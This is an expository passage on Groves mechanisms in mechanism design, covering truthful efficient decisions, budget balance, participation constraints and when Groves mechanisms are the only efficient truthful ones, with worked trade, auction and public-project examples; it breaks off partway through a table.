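# Groves mechanisms: when efficient, truthful decisions can also balance the budget and leave no participant worse off

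## What is being asked of a mechanism, and which terms are needed?

A Groves mechanism is a rule for making a collective decision using money payments. Each participant reports how much each possible outcome is worth to them, the rule picks the outcome with the largest total reported value, and the payments make honest reporting each participant's best choice. Groves mechanisms belong to mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and looks for rules that would produce it among people who hold private information and pursue their own interests. William Vickrey had the basic idea for auctions in 1961, Edward Clarke applied it to public goods in 1971, and Theodore Groves, for whom the whole family of mechanisms is named, followed in 1973.

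According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), economists before 1970 generally believed that no society could provide public goods at an efficient level, because people would hide how much they valued them. Clarke and Groves showed that suitable payments remove the reason to hide this. In general, however, these payments do not sum to zero. They may leave a deficit that someone outside the group has to cover, or a surplus that the group cannot simply return to its members without weakening their incentive to be honest. Some Groves payments also leave a participant worse off than if they had not taken part. When can a designer avoid these problems?

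### A trade with four possible cases

A seller owns a good that a buyer might want. The good is worth either 1 or 3 to the buyer, and parting with it costs the seller either 0 or 2. Each knows only their own number. This gives four possible cases, written with the buyer's value first and the seller's cost second. Trade creates a gain of 1 at (1,0), 3 at (3,0) and 1 at (3,2). At (1,2) trade would destroy value, so the seller should keep the good and the gain is 0.

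What prices would make both sides honest, and both willing to take part, without a subsidy from outside?

A natural first rule sets the price halfway between the reported value and the reported cost, which gives 0.5 at (1,0), 1.5 at (3,0) and 2.5 at (3,2). If both traders tell the truth, neither loses and the budget balances, but each can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose the buyer's value is 3 and the seller's cost is 0. The buyer earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 if she reports truthfully, but 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 if she claims a value of 1. The seller can likewise raise his price from 1.5 to 2.5 by claiming a cost of 2.

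The seller can still gain by lying when he cannot see the buyer's value. If his cost is 0 and he thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be 1 or 3, honesty earns him 1 on average. Claiming a cost of 2 earns him 1.25, even though it prevents trade when the buyer's value is 1. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), works through the same failure with a seller whose value is 0 or 80 and a buyer whose value is 20 or 100. In that example, the seller whose value is 0 expects 30 from honesty and 45 from lying.

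A fixed price removes the temptation to misreport, because no report can change it. But trade at (1,0) requires a price of at most 1, and trade at (3,2) requires a price of at least 2, so no single price works for both.

The failure of two simple schemes is little evidence about more complex ones, in which the price depends on the reports in a less obvious way or the buyer pays a different amount from what the seller receives. The question is also not yet precise, because "honest", "willing" and "without a subsidy" can each mean several things.

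### Types, payments and outside options

The *type* of participant i, written vᵢ, is the money value that i puts on each possible outcome, and it is i's private information. The example has two outcomes, trade and no trade. A buyer of type 3 values trade at 3 and no trade at 0. Sellers' types are labeled by cost, so a seller of type 2 values trade at −2 and no trade at 0. A *type profile* v lists one type for each participant, and v₋ᵢ is the same list without i's type. A participant's *type space* is the set of types that the designer considers possible for that participant, here {1, 3} for the buyer and {0, 2} for the seller.

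A participant's *utility* is the value of the chosen outcome minus his or her payment, vᵢ(a) − pᵢ for outcome a. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. They assume that a unit of money is worth the same to everybody, rich or poor, so payments shift utility between people without changing the total, and it makes sense to add values up. *Welfare* W(v) is the largest total value that any outcome gives the participants at profile v, before payments. In the example it equals the gains already listed: 1, 3, 1 and 0. Without quasi-linear preferences, the options are much narrower. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that in quite general environments dictatorship is the only rule that makes honesty best whatever others do.

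A positive payment goes from the participant to the mechanism. When the good changes hands at a price of 1.5, the buyer's payment is 1.5, the seller's is −1.5, and the sum is zero. This sign convention varies between papers, which matters when comparing formulas. In *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, Nakamura (2026) uses pᵢ for money received, so the inequality in his condition against subsidies is reversed.

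The *outside option* is what a participant gets by staying out. In the example it is zero for both, because the buyer keeps her money and the seller avoids his cost. In *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) instead include the value of a good the seller keeps in his utility, so his outside option is that value rather than zero. This difference in accounting changes nothing of substance.

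Changing who owns the good at the start does change the problem. Suppose the person who values it at 1 or 3 already owns it, and the person who values it at 0 or 2 may buy it. Trade is worthwhile only when the owner values the good at 1 and the buyer values it at 2. With a fixed price of 1.5, they trade only in that case. Both can be honest, neither loses, and no subsidy is needed. Myerson also reverses the ownership in his example, with a price of 50. The two people value the good as before, but what each keeps if there is no deal has changed.

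### Why it is enough to ask for types

Real institutions rarely ask people to report their types. People haggle, submit sealed bids or make offers in rounds. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) defines a mechanism in the usual general way, as a set of messages for each participant and a function from the messages to an outcome, which here includes the payments. In a *direct mechanism*, each message is a reported type, so the mechanism specifies an outcome a(v) and payments pᵢ(v) for every profile of reports v.

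The *revelation principle* lets theorists consider only direct mechanisms. An equilibrium of a mechanism is a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium and leads to the same outcomes.

To prove this, suppose that a participant of type t sends the message m(t) in the original mechanism. The new mechanism collects a type from each participant, works out the message that type would have sent, and feeds it into the original. Reporting t′ instead of t then has the same effect as sending m(t′) instead of m(t) in the original. A participant of type t had no reason to do that, so the false report gains them nothing. *Complexity of Mechanism Design (2014)* describes the construction as an interface layer that acts strategically on each participant's behalf, so participants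 have no reason to mislead it.

Splitting the difference illustrates the principle. With all types equally likely, there is an equilibrium in which the seller always claims a cost of 2 and the buyer tells the truth. A seller with cost 0 expects to earn 1.25 by claiming 2 and 1 by telling the truth. A buyer with value 3 faces a price of 2.5 and earns 0.5 by telling the truth, but would earn nothing by claiming 1. Trade therefore happens at 2.5 whenever the buyer's value is 3. A direct mechanism that posts a price of 2.5 has the same result and gives nobody a reason to lie. Both mechanisms lose the gain from trade when the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's cost is 0.

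Impossibility theorems rely heavily on the principle. If no direct mechanism with honest reporting meets a given list of requirements, then no equilibrium of any mechanism meets them. But the principle guarantees only that honesty is *an* equilibrium of the new mechanism. There may be others with worse outcomes, and ensuring that every equilibrium is good is a separate and harder problem.

### The four requirements

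A mechanism is *efficient* if the outcome a(v) attains W(v) at every profile the designer must allow for. In the example, this means trade at (1,0), (3,0) and (3,2), and no trade at (1,2). The definition does not mention money. Yoon (2020), in *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, warns that some authors use "efficiency" to mean an efficient outcome and a balanced budget combined. One reason for this broader usage is that, as Babaioff and colleagues point out, any money the buyer pays that the seller does not receive is lost to both of them.

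A mechanism is *truthful* if honest reporting is best for each participant whatever the others report:

vᵢ(a(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(a(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)

for every participant i, every true type vᵢ, every false report vᵢ′ and every v₋ᵢ. The technical name is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. A mechanism is *truthful in expectation*, or Bayesian incentive compatible, if the inequality holds on average over v₋ᵢ, given known probabilities and honest reports from the others.

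The budget is *exactly balanced* if the payments of all participants sum to zero. There is *no deficit* if the sum is zero or more, meaning the participants together pay in at least as much as they receive. A mechanism is *individually rational* if no participant is worse off taking part than staying out. If staying out is worth zero to each participant i, this means vᵢ(a(v)) − pᵢ(v) ≥ 0.

Apart from efficiency, each requirement comes in more than one strength.

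| Requirement | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Honesty is best whatever the others report | Honesty is best on average, if the others are honest |
| Budget: how much | Payments sum to exactly zero ("strong" balance) | Payments sum to zero or more ("weak" balance, no deficit) |
| Budget: when | At every profile | On average over profiles |
| Participation | No loss at any profile, judged after the others' types are known ("ex post") | No loss on average, judged when a participant knows only his or her own type ("interim") |

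A still weaker participation condition judges the average before people know even their own types ("ex ante").

One of Myerson's mechanisms gives an idea of how much these differences matter in practice. A seller is eager if he values the good at 0, and a buyer is eager if she values it at 100. When both are eager, they trade for certain at 50. When only one is, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price of 80 if the buyer is the eager one and 20 if the seller is. An eager seller then expects 33.33 whether he is honest or not, so honesty is a best choice on average. But if he learns that the buyer has reported 100, honesty earns him 50, while pretending not to be eager earns him 5/6 × 80, or about 66.67. The mechanism works only as long as the reports stay secret and the traders hold the probabilities that the designer thinks they hold, whereas a truthful mechanism requires neither condition.

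The term "truthful in expectation" can mislead. Computer scientists often use it for a mechanism with lotteries in which honesty gives each participant the best average result over the mechanism's own coin flips, whatever the others report. This is much closer to the stronger version of truthfulness than to the Bayesian one.

### Theorems that only seem to disagree

In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) asks whether a computer can quickly find the best mechanism for a small group, and lists the variants: either kind of truthfulness, strong or weak balance, and ex post or interim participation. These choices alone make eight different problems. A theorem about one need not hold for another, and many apparent contradictions in this literature disappear once it is clear which version each result addresses.

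Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the late 1970s that no efficient and truthful mechanism can balance the budget in many public-good problems. At about the same time, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet constructed an efficient mechanism with a balanced budget. The two results are compatible because the second mechanism is truthful only in expectation. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, some people would also rather not take part in it once they know their own type.

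Requiring voluntary participation causes a second conflict. In 1983 Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that a buyer and a seller whose values vary independently over the same continuous range cannot trade efficiently without a subsidy, even if truthfulness and participation need hold only on average. Yet *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms (2016)* cites a 1987 result in which a group allocates a single object efficiently, the budget balances, and everyone is willing to take part on average. Participants in that setting have different outside options because they hold property rights in the object. The same paper mentions that Groves mechanisms balance the budget in sequencing problems, where people wait in line for a service. Those problems differ in the participants' types. The 1983 theorem does not settle the running example either, because the theorem concerns continuous ranges and the example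 has just two types on each side.

How much the difference between exact balance and no deficit matters depends on the other requirements. Babaioff and colleagues report that when types are independent, and truthfulness and participation need only be worthwhile on average, a designer can turn any trading mechanism without an average deficit into one that balances exactly at every profile, without making the traders worse off. This is no longer true when honesty must be best whatever the other trader reports. For that case, they construct mechanisms with lotteries in which the buyer sometimes pays more than the seller receives, but the traders' expected surplus is arbitrarily larger than any exactly balanced mechanism could give them.

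### Which combinations must the designer allow for?

So far, "at every profile" has meant at every profile that can be built from the two type spaces, which in the example is all four pairs. The set D of *admissible profiles*, those the designer must allow for, is then a *product set*, meaning it contains every combination of individually possible types.

Now suppose the designer knows that (3,0) cannot occur. The buyer's value may still be 3 and the seller's cost may still be 0, but not both at once, so the remaining three profiles do not form a product set. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) gives a natural example, in which an auctioneer does not know an item's quality but knows that the bids will all be near a high value or all near a low one. A mixture of high and low bids cannot occur, although each bid is possible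 on its own.

An unlikely profile can still belong to D, the set of admissible profiles. If a requirement must hold at every profile in D, a one-in-a-million profile matters as much as any other, but it has little effect on a requirement that must hold only on average.

Ruling out a profile also complicates the definition of truthfulness. If the designer receives the reports (3,0), somebody has lied, but the designer cannot tell who. The truth may be (3,2) with a false report from the seller, or (1,0) with a false report from the buyer. Prasad and colleagues compare honesty only with lies that lead to another admissible profile, so neither of these lies counts. Nakamura holds that one cannot define truthfulness directly on a set that excludes some profiles. He starts from mechanisms with arbitrary messages, in which each participant has a message that is best whatever the others send, and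 proves a version of the revelation principle for them. The resulting direct mechanism must specify an outcome and payments for every combination of individually possible types, including (3,0), and honesty must be best at all of them. Efficiency, balance and participation need to hold only at the profiles that can occur. Nakamura's definition is therefore more demanding than that of Prasad and colleagues.

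## How does a Groves mechanism make truth-telling the best choice?

When the two traders split the difference, the buyer can lower the price by understating her value, which saves her exactly what it costs the seller. A Groves mechanism removes this incentive by making each participant's payment include the full effect of his or her report on everyone else.

### The payment and the proof

The designer chooses an efficient outcome a(v) for the reported profile v and charges participant i

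pᵢ(v) = hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a(v)).

The sum on the right is the total value that the other participants report for the chosen outcome. Participant i receives that amount in money and pays the *free term* hᵢ, which can be any function that depends only on the others' reports.

To see why honesty is best, suppose that i's true type is vᵢ, that i reports vᵢ′, and that the others report v₋ᵢ. Write a′ for the outcome that follows. Participant i's utility is then

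vᵢ(a′) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a′) − hᵢ(v₋ᵢ).

The first two parts add up to the total value of a′, calculated from i's true type and the others' reports. If i reports honestly, the designer picks the outcome that maximizes this total, so a lie can't make it larger. The last part doesn't depend on i's report, so i can't gain by lying.

*Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) gives essentially this argument. The argument holds even if the others lie, because i's utility is still i's true value plus the false values they report, minus the free term, and i still maximizes it by being honest. The argument also doesn't use probabilities or any condition on the type spaces, which may be finite or continuous.

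If everyone is honest, participant i's utility is W(v) − hᵢ(v₋ᵢ), which is total welfare minus an amount that i cannot influence.

In the trading example with both free terms set to zero, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value when the good changes hands. At (3,0) the buyer pays 0 and the seller receives 3. Claiming a value of 1 no longer helps the buyer, because she pays the seller's reported cost, and the seller cannot raise his price by claiming a cost of 2. Each trader ends up with a utility of 3, for a total of 6, but the trade creates a gain of only 3, so an outside party has to supply the other 3.

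### From Vickrey's auction to the pivot rule

Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) proposed selling an object by sealed bids to the highest bidder, at a price equal to the second-highest bid. If three bidders value the object at 10, 7 and 4 and bid those amounts, the first wins and pays 7. A bidder who bids below her value cannot lower the price she pays if she wins, but she may lose the object when she could have bought it for less than her value. Bidding above her value changes the result only when it makes her win at a price higher than the object is worth to her. Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid, which would not be an improvement because people would then bid above their values, by amounts that depend on what they expect others to bid.

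The same paper describes a public agency that buys from several sellers and resells to several buyers. The agency collects everyone's supply and demand curves and pays or charges them so that nobody gains directly from a false report. With one buyer, one seller and one good, this scheme reduces to the rule above with the free terms set to zero, and has the same defect. Vickrey doubted that the scheme could ever justify its cost in public funds. He thought, but did not prove, that any change that reduced the cost either required outside knowledge of the right price or gave the traders a reason to lie again. According to Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, economists largely ignored his discovery for a decade.

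*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) deals with goods that everybody shares. Before anyone reports, society assigns each person a share of the cost, and together these shares cover it in full. People then report how much they value different quantities, and society produces the efficient quantity. Each person pays a fixed charge, which depends only on the others' reports, and a variable charge for moving output away from the level it would otherwise have had. If every unit costs the same to produce, the two charges add up to the person's assigned share of the cost plus the net loss that their report causes the others.

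Economists call the general version of this idea the *pivot rule*. It sets the free term equal to the most that the others could get if i's preferences did not count:

hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) = maxₐ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a).

Participant i therefore pays the difference between the others' best possible total and the total they actually get. This payment is never negative, and it is positive only if i is *pivotal*, meaning that i's report changes the decision in a way that lowers the others' total. Economists call that loss an externality, and Krishna and Perry (1998) point out in *Efficient Mechanism Design* that Vickrey's auction and Clarke's rule both charge participants exactly the externality they cause.

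When a single object is for sale, the pivot rule gives the second-price auction. If bidder i wins, the others get nothing. Without i, the highest bidder among them would have won the object, so i pays that rival's value. If i loses, the same rival gets the object with or without i, so i pays nothing. When several identical objects are for sale, and each additional one is worth no more to a bidder than the one before, a bidder who wins k of them pays the sum of the k highest losing bids from other bidders.

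### A public decision with money left over

Suppose three people must decide whether to go ahead with a project that costs 9, and each person's share of the cost is 3. The project is worth 8 to the first person and 1 to each of the others. After subtracting these shares, their net values are 5, −2 and −2. These add up to 1, so the project should go ahead.

Without the first person, the other two would reject the project. Her report makes them worse off by 4 in total, so under the pivot rule she pays 4. Without the second person, the remaining values would be 5 and −2, and the project would still go ahead, so he pays nothing. The third person also pays nothing. The cost shares already cover the project, so the first person's payment of 4 is left over.

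Nobody can do better by lying. The first person pays 4 whatever value she reports above 4. If she reports less than 4, the project stops and she gets 0 instead of 5 − 4 = 1. The second person can stop the project only by claiming a loss of more than 3, but he would then be pivotal and pay 3 to avoid a loss of 2.

Splitting the leftover 4 equally between the second and third people would give them a reason to exaggerate their losses. The second could claim a loss of 2.9, which would raise the first person's payment to 4.9 and the second person's share from 2 to 2.45. But if the 4 is not returned to them, each ends up 2 worse off than without the project, because the pivot rule charges people for the harm they cause without compensating those harmed.

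What the others could get "without" a participant is also ambiguous. If the seller in the trading example drops out, his good could stay behind or leave with him. Both versions are truthful and efficient, but they differ in who can lose money. Under the formula above, the good stays, since every outcome remains available. The seller's free term is then the buyer's value, and he receives nothing when he hands over the good. This version never runs a deficit, but a seller with a cost of 2 gives his good away for nothing when the buyer's value is 3, which leaves him worse off than if he had not taken part. If the seller instead takes the good with him, his free term is zero and he receives the buyer's full value when they trade. He never loses, but an outsider must cover the deficit.

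### Groves's family and its budget

Vickrey and Clarke each solved a particular problem, but Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, found a principle that applies whatever the group is deciding. He considered a firm whose head coordinates several units, each run by a manager who knows things the head does not. Paying managers for making the right decisions works only if the head already knows what those decisions are. Giving them a share of total profit also works, but the head must observe that profit, and one manager's bad decision reduces everybody's pay. Under Groves's scheme, each manager keeps the profit of his own unit. The head adds the profits expected from the rest of the firm, calculated from the managers' reports, and subtracts a constant. Each manager's expected income is therefore the expected profit of the whole firm minus that constant.

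Groves presented an early version in 1970, before Clarke's paper. In that version, honesty was best only on average, and only if the other managers also behaved as the head intended. Holmström credits Groves and Martin Loeb with the proof, published in 1975, that honesty is best whatever the others report, and notes that Clarke had shown this earlier for types that a single number can describe. The subtracted term in the 1973 paper is a constant, so its formula does not cover the pivot rule, whose free term varies with the others' reports.

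How much money does a Groves mechanism collect? Adding up the payments of all n participants gives

Σᵢ pᵢ(v) = Σᵢ hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a(v)).

In the double sum, each participant's value for the chosen outcome appears once in the payment of every other participant, which makes n − 1 times. Since these values add up to W(v), the total is

Σᵢ pᵢ(v) = Σᵢ hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) − (n − 1)W(v).

This is the *budget identity*. It gives the right totals for the examples so far:

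| Example | Sum of free terms | (n − 1)W | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction with values 10, 7 and 4 | 7 + 10 + 10 = 27 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 7 |
| Project with net values 5, −2 and −2 | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 |
| Trade at (3,0), seller takes the good with him | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 × 3 = 3 | −3 |
| Trade at (3,2), good stays behind | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 |

In the auction, the 7 goes to a seller who is not one of the participants. In the other examples, a total other than zero means waste or a subsidy.

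The budget balances exactly if the free terms add up to (n − 1)W(v) at every admissible profile, and there is no deficit if they add up to at least that much. *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1975) gives an equivalent balance condition for firms that share the cost of a common input. If staying out is worth zero, i is willing to take part only if hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) is at most W(v). This condition is hardest to meet for i's weakest type, the one that gains least from taking part. The designer therefore needs free terms that are large enough to avoid a deficit but small enough that everyone takes part.

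Efficiency and truthfulness no longer need attention, because every choice of free terms delivers both. What remains is to choose the free terms. In the trading example there are only four numbers to find. Let β₀ and β₂ be the buyer's free term when the seller reports a cost of 0 or 2, and let σ₁ and σ₃ be the seller's free term when the buyer reports a value of 1 or 3. Exact balance requires

β₀ + σ₁ = 1, β₀ + σ₃ = 3, β₂ + σ₃ = 1 and β₂ + σ₁ = 0.

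These four numbers completely describe the payments of any Groves mechanism for this trade. The search over them covers every efficient and truthful mechanism only if all such mechanisms are Groves mechanisms. Holmström proved that this holds for type spaces that contain every mixture of any two of their types, but it can fail for finite type spaces like the ones here.

Researchers are still studying how to choose the free terms. In *Endogenous shareholding auctions*, Mackenzie and Trudeau (2026) study a seller who decides how many units to produce after seeing the bids. They find free terms that give bidders some of the profit without any bidder preferring another's deal.

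### What the construction assumes

The proof adds a participant's value for the outcome to a sum of money, so it needs utility that is linear in money. Suppose a homeowner would pay up to 8 for a park if she owed nothing else, but only 5 after paying a fixed charge of 50. The free term is such a charge. It depends on her neighbours' reports, so she does not know it when she makes her own and cannot tell whether to report 8 or 5. Clarke explicitly assumed such effects away, which is reasonable when the sums are small compared with people's wealth. Without the assumption, truthful rules still exist in some special settings, such as the sale of different objects to buyers who each want only one, for which Mackenzie and Trudeau cite results.

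Participants must also be able to pay. Suppose the bidder who values the object at 10 has only 6 in cash. If she bids honestly, she wins at a price of 7, which she cannot pay. If she bids 6, the object goes to someone who values it less.

A third assumption is that each person's value depends only on their own type. When two oil companies bid for a drilling site, for example, the first company's survey may reveal something about what the site is worth to the second. The second company's value, which sets the price the first pays if it wins, then depends partly on the first company's report. The first company can therefore lower its own price by reporting a poor survey. Chung and Ely (2019) explain in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* that modified Vickrey auctions can restore efficiency and a reason to be honest, but that whether honesty is a bidder's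 best choice then generally depends on what the others do.

Finally, the proof considers only one person lying at a time. In the project example, suppose the second and third people agree to each claim a loss of 6. The project then fails. Either claim would have been enough to stop it, so neither person is pivotal and neither pays anything. Each saves 2, whereas either of them would have had to pay 3 to stop the project alone.

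Clarke considered deals among participants, but mainly deals to reduce the surplus money. He argued that these would not change the efficient quantity and would be worth little except in the smallest groups. With more than ten people, and assigned prices that differ by about 10 percent from what the last unit is worth to each person, he estimated the surplus at no more than 0.05 percent of the cost. But the two opponents of the project want to change the decision itself, and what they gain from that does not depend on the size of the surplus.

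Auctions have the same weakness. If the bidder with a value of 7 agrees to stay away, the winner pays 4 instead of 7, and the two can share the 3 saved. Vickrey worried that a corrupt sales agent might arrange such a deal by showing the top bid to the runner-up and offering a bribe. The seller may also cheat by having an accomplice enter a bid just below the highest one. To prevent this, Vickrey proposed that a trusted third party receive and certify all the bids before the seller sees any of them.

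## On which type spaces are Groves mechanisms the only efficient truthful ones?

On many type spaces, every efficient truthful mechanism is a Groves mechanism, so an impossibility proved for Groves mechanisms applies to all efficient truthful mechanisms. Yoon notes that a search for such mechanisms that also balance the budget or protect participants from losses can therefore be limited to Groves mechanisms. But some type spaces allow other efficient truthful mechanisms, as in the trade between the buyer and the seller.

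### A truthful price that no Groves mechanism charges

When the seller's cost is 2, trade is efficient if the buyer's value is 3 but not if it is 1. Suppose the buyer pays 2.5 if she gets the good and nothing otherwise. If her value is 3, she gains 0.5 by being honest and nothing by claiming 1, and if her value is 1, she gains nothing by being honest and would lose 1.5 by claiming 3. She therefore has no reason to lie, and the decision is efficient.

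No Groves mechanism has these payments. The buyer's Groves payment is her free term minus the seller's value, which is −2 if they trade and 0 if they do not. Whatever the free term is, she therefore pays exactly 2 more with trade than without it, although truthfulness alone allows any difference from 1 to 3. Similarly, when the buyer's value is 1, a Groves mechanism gives the seller exactly 1 more for handing over the good than for keeping it, but any amount from 0 to 2 would keep him truthful.

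A general test shows where this room comes from. Fix the others' types. If two types of participant i lead to the same outcome, they must pay the same amount, because otherwise the one who pays more would report the other type. Let p(a) be the payment that goes with outcome a, and define

h(a) = p(a) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a).

In a Groves mechanism, h(a) is the free term, so it is the same for every outcome that i can bring about. In any other truthful mechanism, h(a) depends on the outcome for at least some reports by the others. Prasad and colleagues use the name "allocation-wise Groves mechanisms" for the general form, in which h(a) may depend on the outcome, and show that every efficient truthful mechanism has this form.

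Now suppose that outcome b is efficient given i's true type. By being honest, i gets the total value of b minus h(b). By claiming a type that leads to outcome a, i gets the total value of a minus h(a). Honesty is best if, for every such a,

h(b) − h(a) ≤ (total value of b) − (total value of a).

The right-hand side is the margin by which b beats a, which can't be negative because b is efficient. In the example, trade beats no trade by 1 if the buyer's value is 3, and no trade beats trade by 1 if her value is 1, so the two values of h can differ by up to 1 in either direction. At a price of 2.5, h is 0.5 for trade and 0 for no trade.

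A designer can therefore depart from the Groves family only if there is a gap in the types. If trade were only just worthwhile for some buyer, the margin would be close to zero, leaving almost no room for other prices.

### From unrestricted values to smooth paths

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that Groves mechanisms are the only efficient truthful ones when the designer must allow for every possible way of valuing the outcomes. If a payment rule is not a Groves rule, an unrestricted type space always contains a type with which a participant gains by lying. Suppose h(b) is larger than h(a) by 0.5. Some type for i makes the total value of b larger than that of a by only 0.2, and makes every other outcome much worse. Efficiency requires b, but i does better by 0.3 by claiming a type that leads to a. In the trading example, a buyer with a value of 2.2 has such a type. She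 should get the good, since it costs the seller only 2 to give it up, but at a price of 2.5 she would rather claim a value of 1.

Green and Laffont also covered type spaces that contain all continuous ways of valuing the outcomes, but a designer can often rule some of these out. A designer who sells a single object usually knows that bidders don't care which rival gets it, and a town planning a park may know that each extra hectare is worth less than the one before. Ruling out types makes it easier for a mechanism to be truthful, because fewer people might want to lie and there are fewer lies to tell. On a smaller type space, Groves mechanisms might therefore not be the only efficient truthful ones. Mark Walker showed in 1978 that they are still the only ones for a rich class of concave values, which are values with diminishing returns.

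Holmström then found a condition that covers these earlier results. A smooth path within the type space must connect any two types of a participant. Along this path, the value of each outcome must change at a well-defined rate, and these rates must have a common limit. If the type space contains every mixture of two types, the straight line between them is usually such a path.

This is enough because total welfare and i's utility must change at the same rate along the path. Let W(y) be welfare at position y on the path, and let U(y) be i's utility there from honest reporting. Let a be the efficient outcome at some position y₀. If the type moves away from y₀ but the outcome stays at a, the total value of a never exceeds W(y), and it equals W(y) at y₀. The two curves touch at y₀ without crossing, so they have the same slope there if both have a slope. Since the others' types are fixed, this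 slope is the rate at which i's own value for a changes.

The same reasoning applies to U. Because honesty is best, i's value for a minus the payment p(a) never exceeds U(y), and it equals U(y) at y₀. So W and U have the same slope wherever both have one, which is almost everywhere. Their difference W − U is the term h, so h has zero slope almost everywhere. The limit on the rates of change prevents h from changing at the remaining points, so h is constant along the whole path. It can therefore depend only on the others' types, which makes the mechanism a Groves mechanism.

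If the buyer's value can be anything from 1 to 3 and the seller's cost is 2, welfare is zero up to a value of 2 and then rises one for one with her value. Under an efficient, truthful mechanism, her utility must equal welfare plus a constant, so if she pays nothing without trade, the price has to be 2. If her value can only be 1 or 3, the price can differ from 2. A price of 2.5 is still efficient and truthful, but W − U is 0 at a value of 1 and 0.5 at a value of 3, so the mechanism is not a Groves mechanism.

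### Connected types and finitely many outcomes

When there are only finitely many outcomes, the path does not need to be smooth. *On Incentive Compatibility and Budget Balancedness in Public Decision Making* (Suijs, 1995) showed that a *connected* type space is enough. Roughly, this means that the space is in one piece. However it is divided into two non-empty parts, at least one part contains types arbitrarily close to a type in the other.

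The proof needs no calculus. Take two truthful payment rules, p and q, for the same decisions, and fix the others' types. Let s and t be two types of participant i that differ by at most ε in the value they put on any outcome. Suppose s leads to outcome a and t leads to outcome b. Under p, type s must not gain by claiming to be t, and type t must not gain by claiming to be s. Together these conditions give

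s(b) − s(a) ≤ p(b) − p(a) ≤ t(b) − t(a).

The payments under q must satisfy the same inequalities. The upper limit exceeds the lower limit by [t(b) − s(b)] + [s(a) − t(a)], which is at most 2ε. So the difference between the two payment rules, p − q, can change by at most 2ε when i's type moves from s to t.

Since each payment rule has one payment per outcome, and there are finitely many outcomes, p − q has finitely many possible values. Suppose it has more than one, and let δ be the smallest distance between any two of them. Changing i's type by less than δ/2 can't change p − q, so types with different values of p − q are at least δ/2 apart. A connected type space can't be split into pieces separated in this way. So p − q has only one value, and the difference between the two payment rules can't depend on i's own type.

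Let q be the Groves payments with the free term set to zero. Then p − q is the term h defined earlier, so p is a Groves payment rule. The step about p and q does not rely on the decision rule being efficient. Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues (2007), in *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence*, prove this more general version, in which the payments for any truthful decision rule are unique up to a term that depends only on the others' reports. The name "revenue equivalence" comes from a related result in auction theory that compares the average revenue of different auctions.

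The bound of 2ε is also informative when there are small gaps between types. Brown University's *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* (2020) uses an auction in which values are whole numbers and the winner pays the second-highest bid plus 1/2. Suppose the highest rival bid is 7 and the rival wins any tie. A bidder with a value of 8 or more prefers to win at 7.50, a bidder with a value of 7 or less prefers to lose, and nobody has a value in between. Any price from 7 to 8 would work, whereas a Groves mechanism would set a price of exactly 7. (If the bidder won ties instead, she could win by bidding 7, and the price could be anything from 6 to 7.) With bids in whole cents, the price could vary by at most a cent, which would rarely be enough to cover a mechanism's deficit.

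### Uniqueness without connectedness

A connected type space is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Suppose the buyer's value is either 1 or anything between 1.5 and 3, and the seller's cost is still 2. The gap between 1 and 1.5 makes no difference, because the decision changes at 2 and the buyer's value can be just above or just below 2. The price is again exactly 2.

Suijs (1996), the published version of the earlier paper, gives necessary and sufficient conditions when there are finitely many alternatives. Heydenreich and colleagues later found a test that also works with infinitely many outcomes and applies to one decision rule at a time. They draw an arrow from each outcome a to each outcome b. Its length is the most that b can cost beyond the price of a without any type that should get b preferring a. Payments are unique if and only if, for every pair of outcomes, the lengths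 of the shortest route from one to the other and the shortest route back add up to zero. For the buyer with values 1 and 3, the arrow from no trade to trade has length 3 and the arrow back has length −1. The sum is 2, which is the width of the range of possible prices.

When decisions are efficient, the others' values cancel out over a round trip, so its length is the sum of the smallest margin at each step. Margins are never negative, so with finitely many outcomes the length is zero only if every step is a tie or comes arbitrarily close to a tie.

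Even a finite type space can pass this test. Heydenreich and colleagues describe a participant with three types, x, y and z, and three outcomes, a, b and c. The rule in their example is efficient if the others value the outcomes at 0, −3 and −1 in total. Adding these to the participant's own values gives the following total values:

| Type | a | b | c | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 2 | a |
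| y | 1 | 1 | 0 | b |
| z | 2 | 2 | 2 | c |

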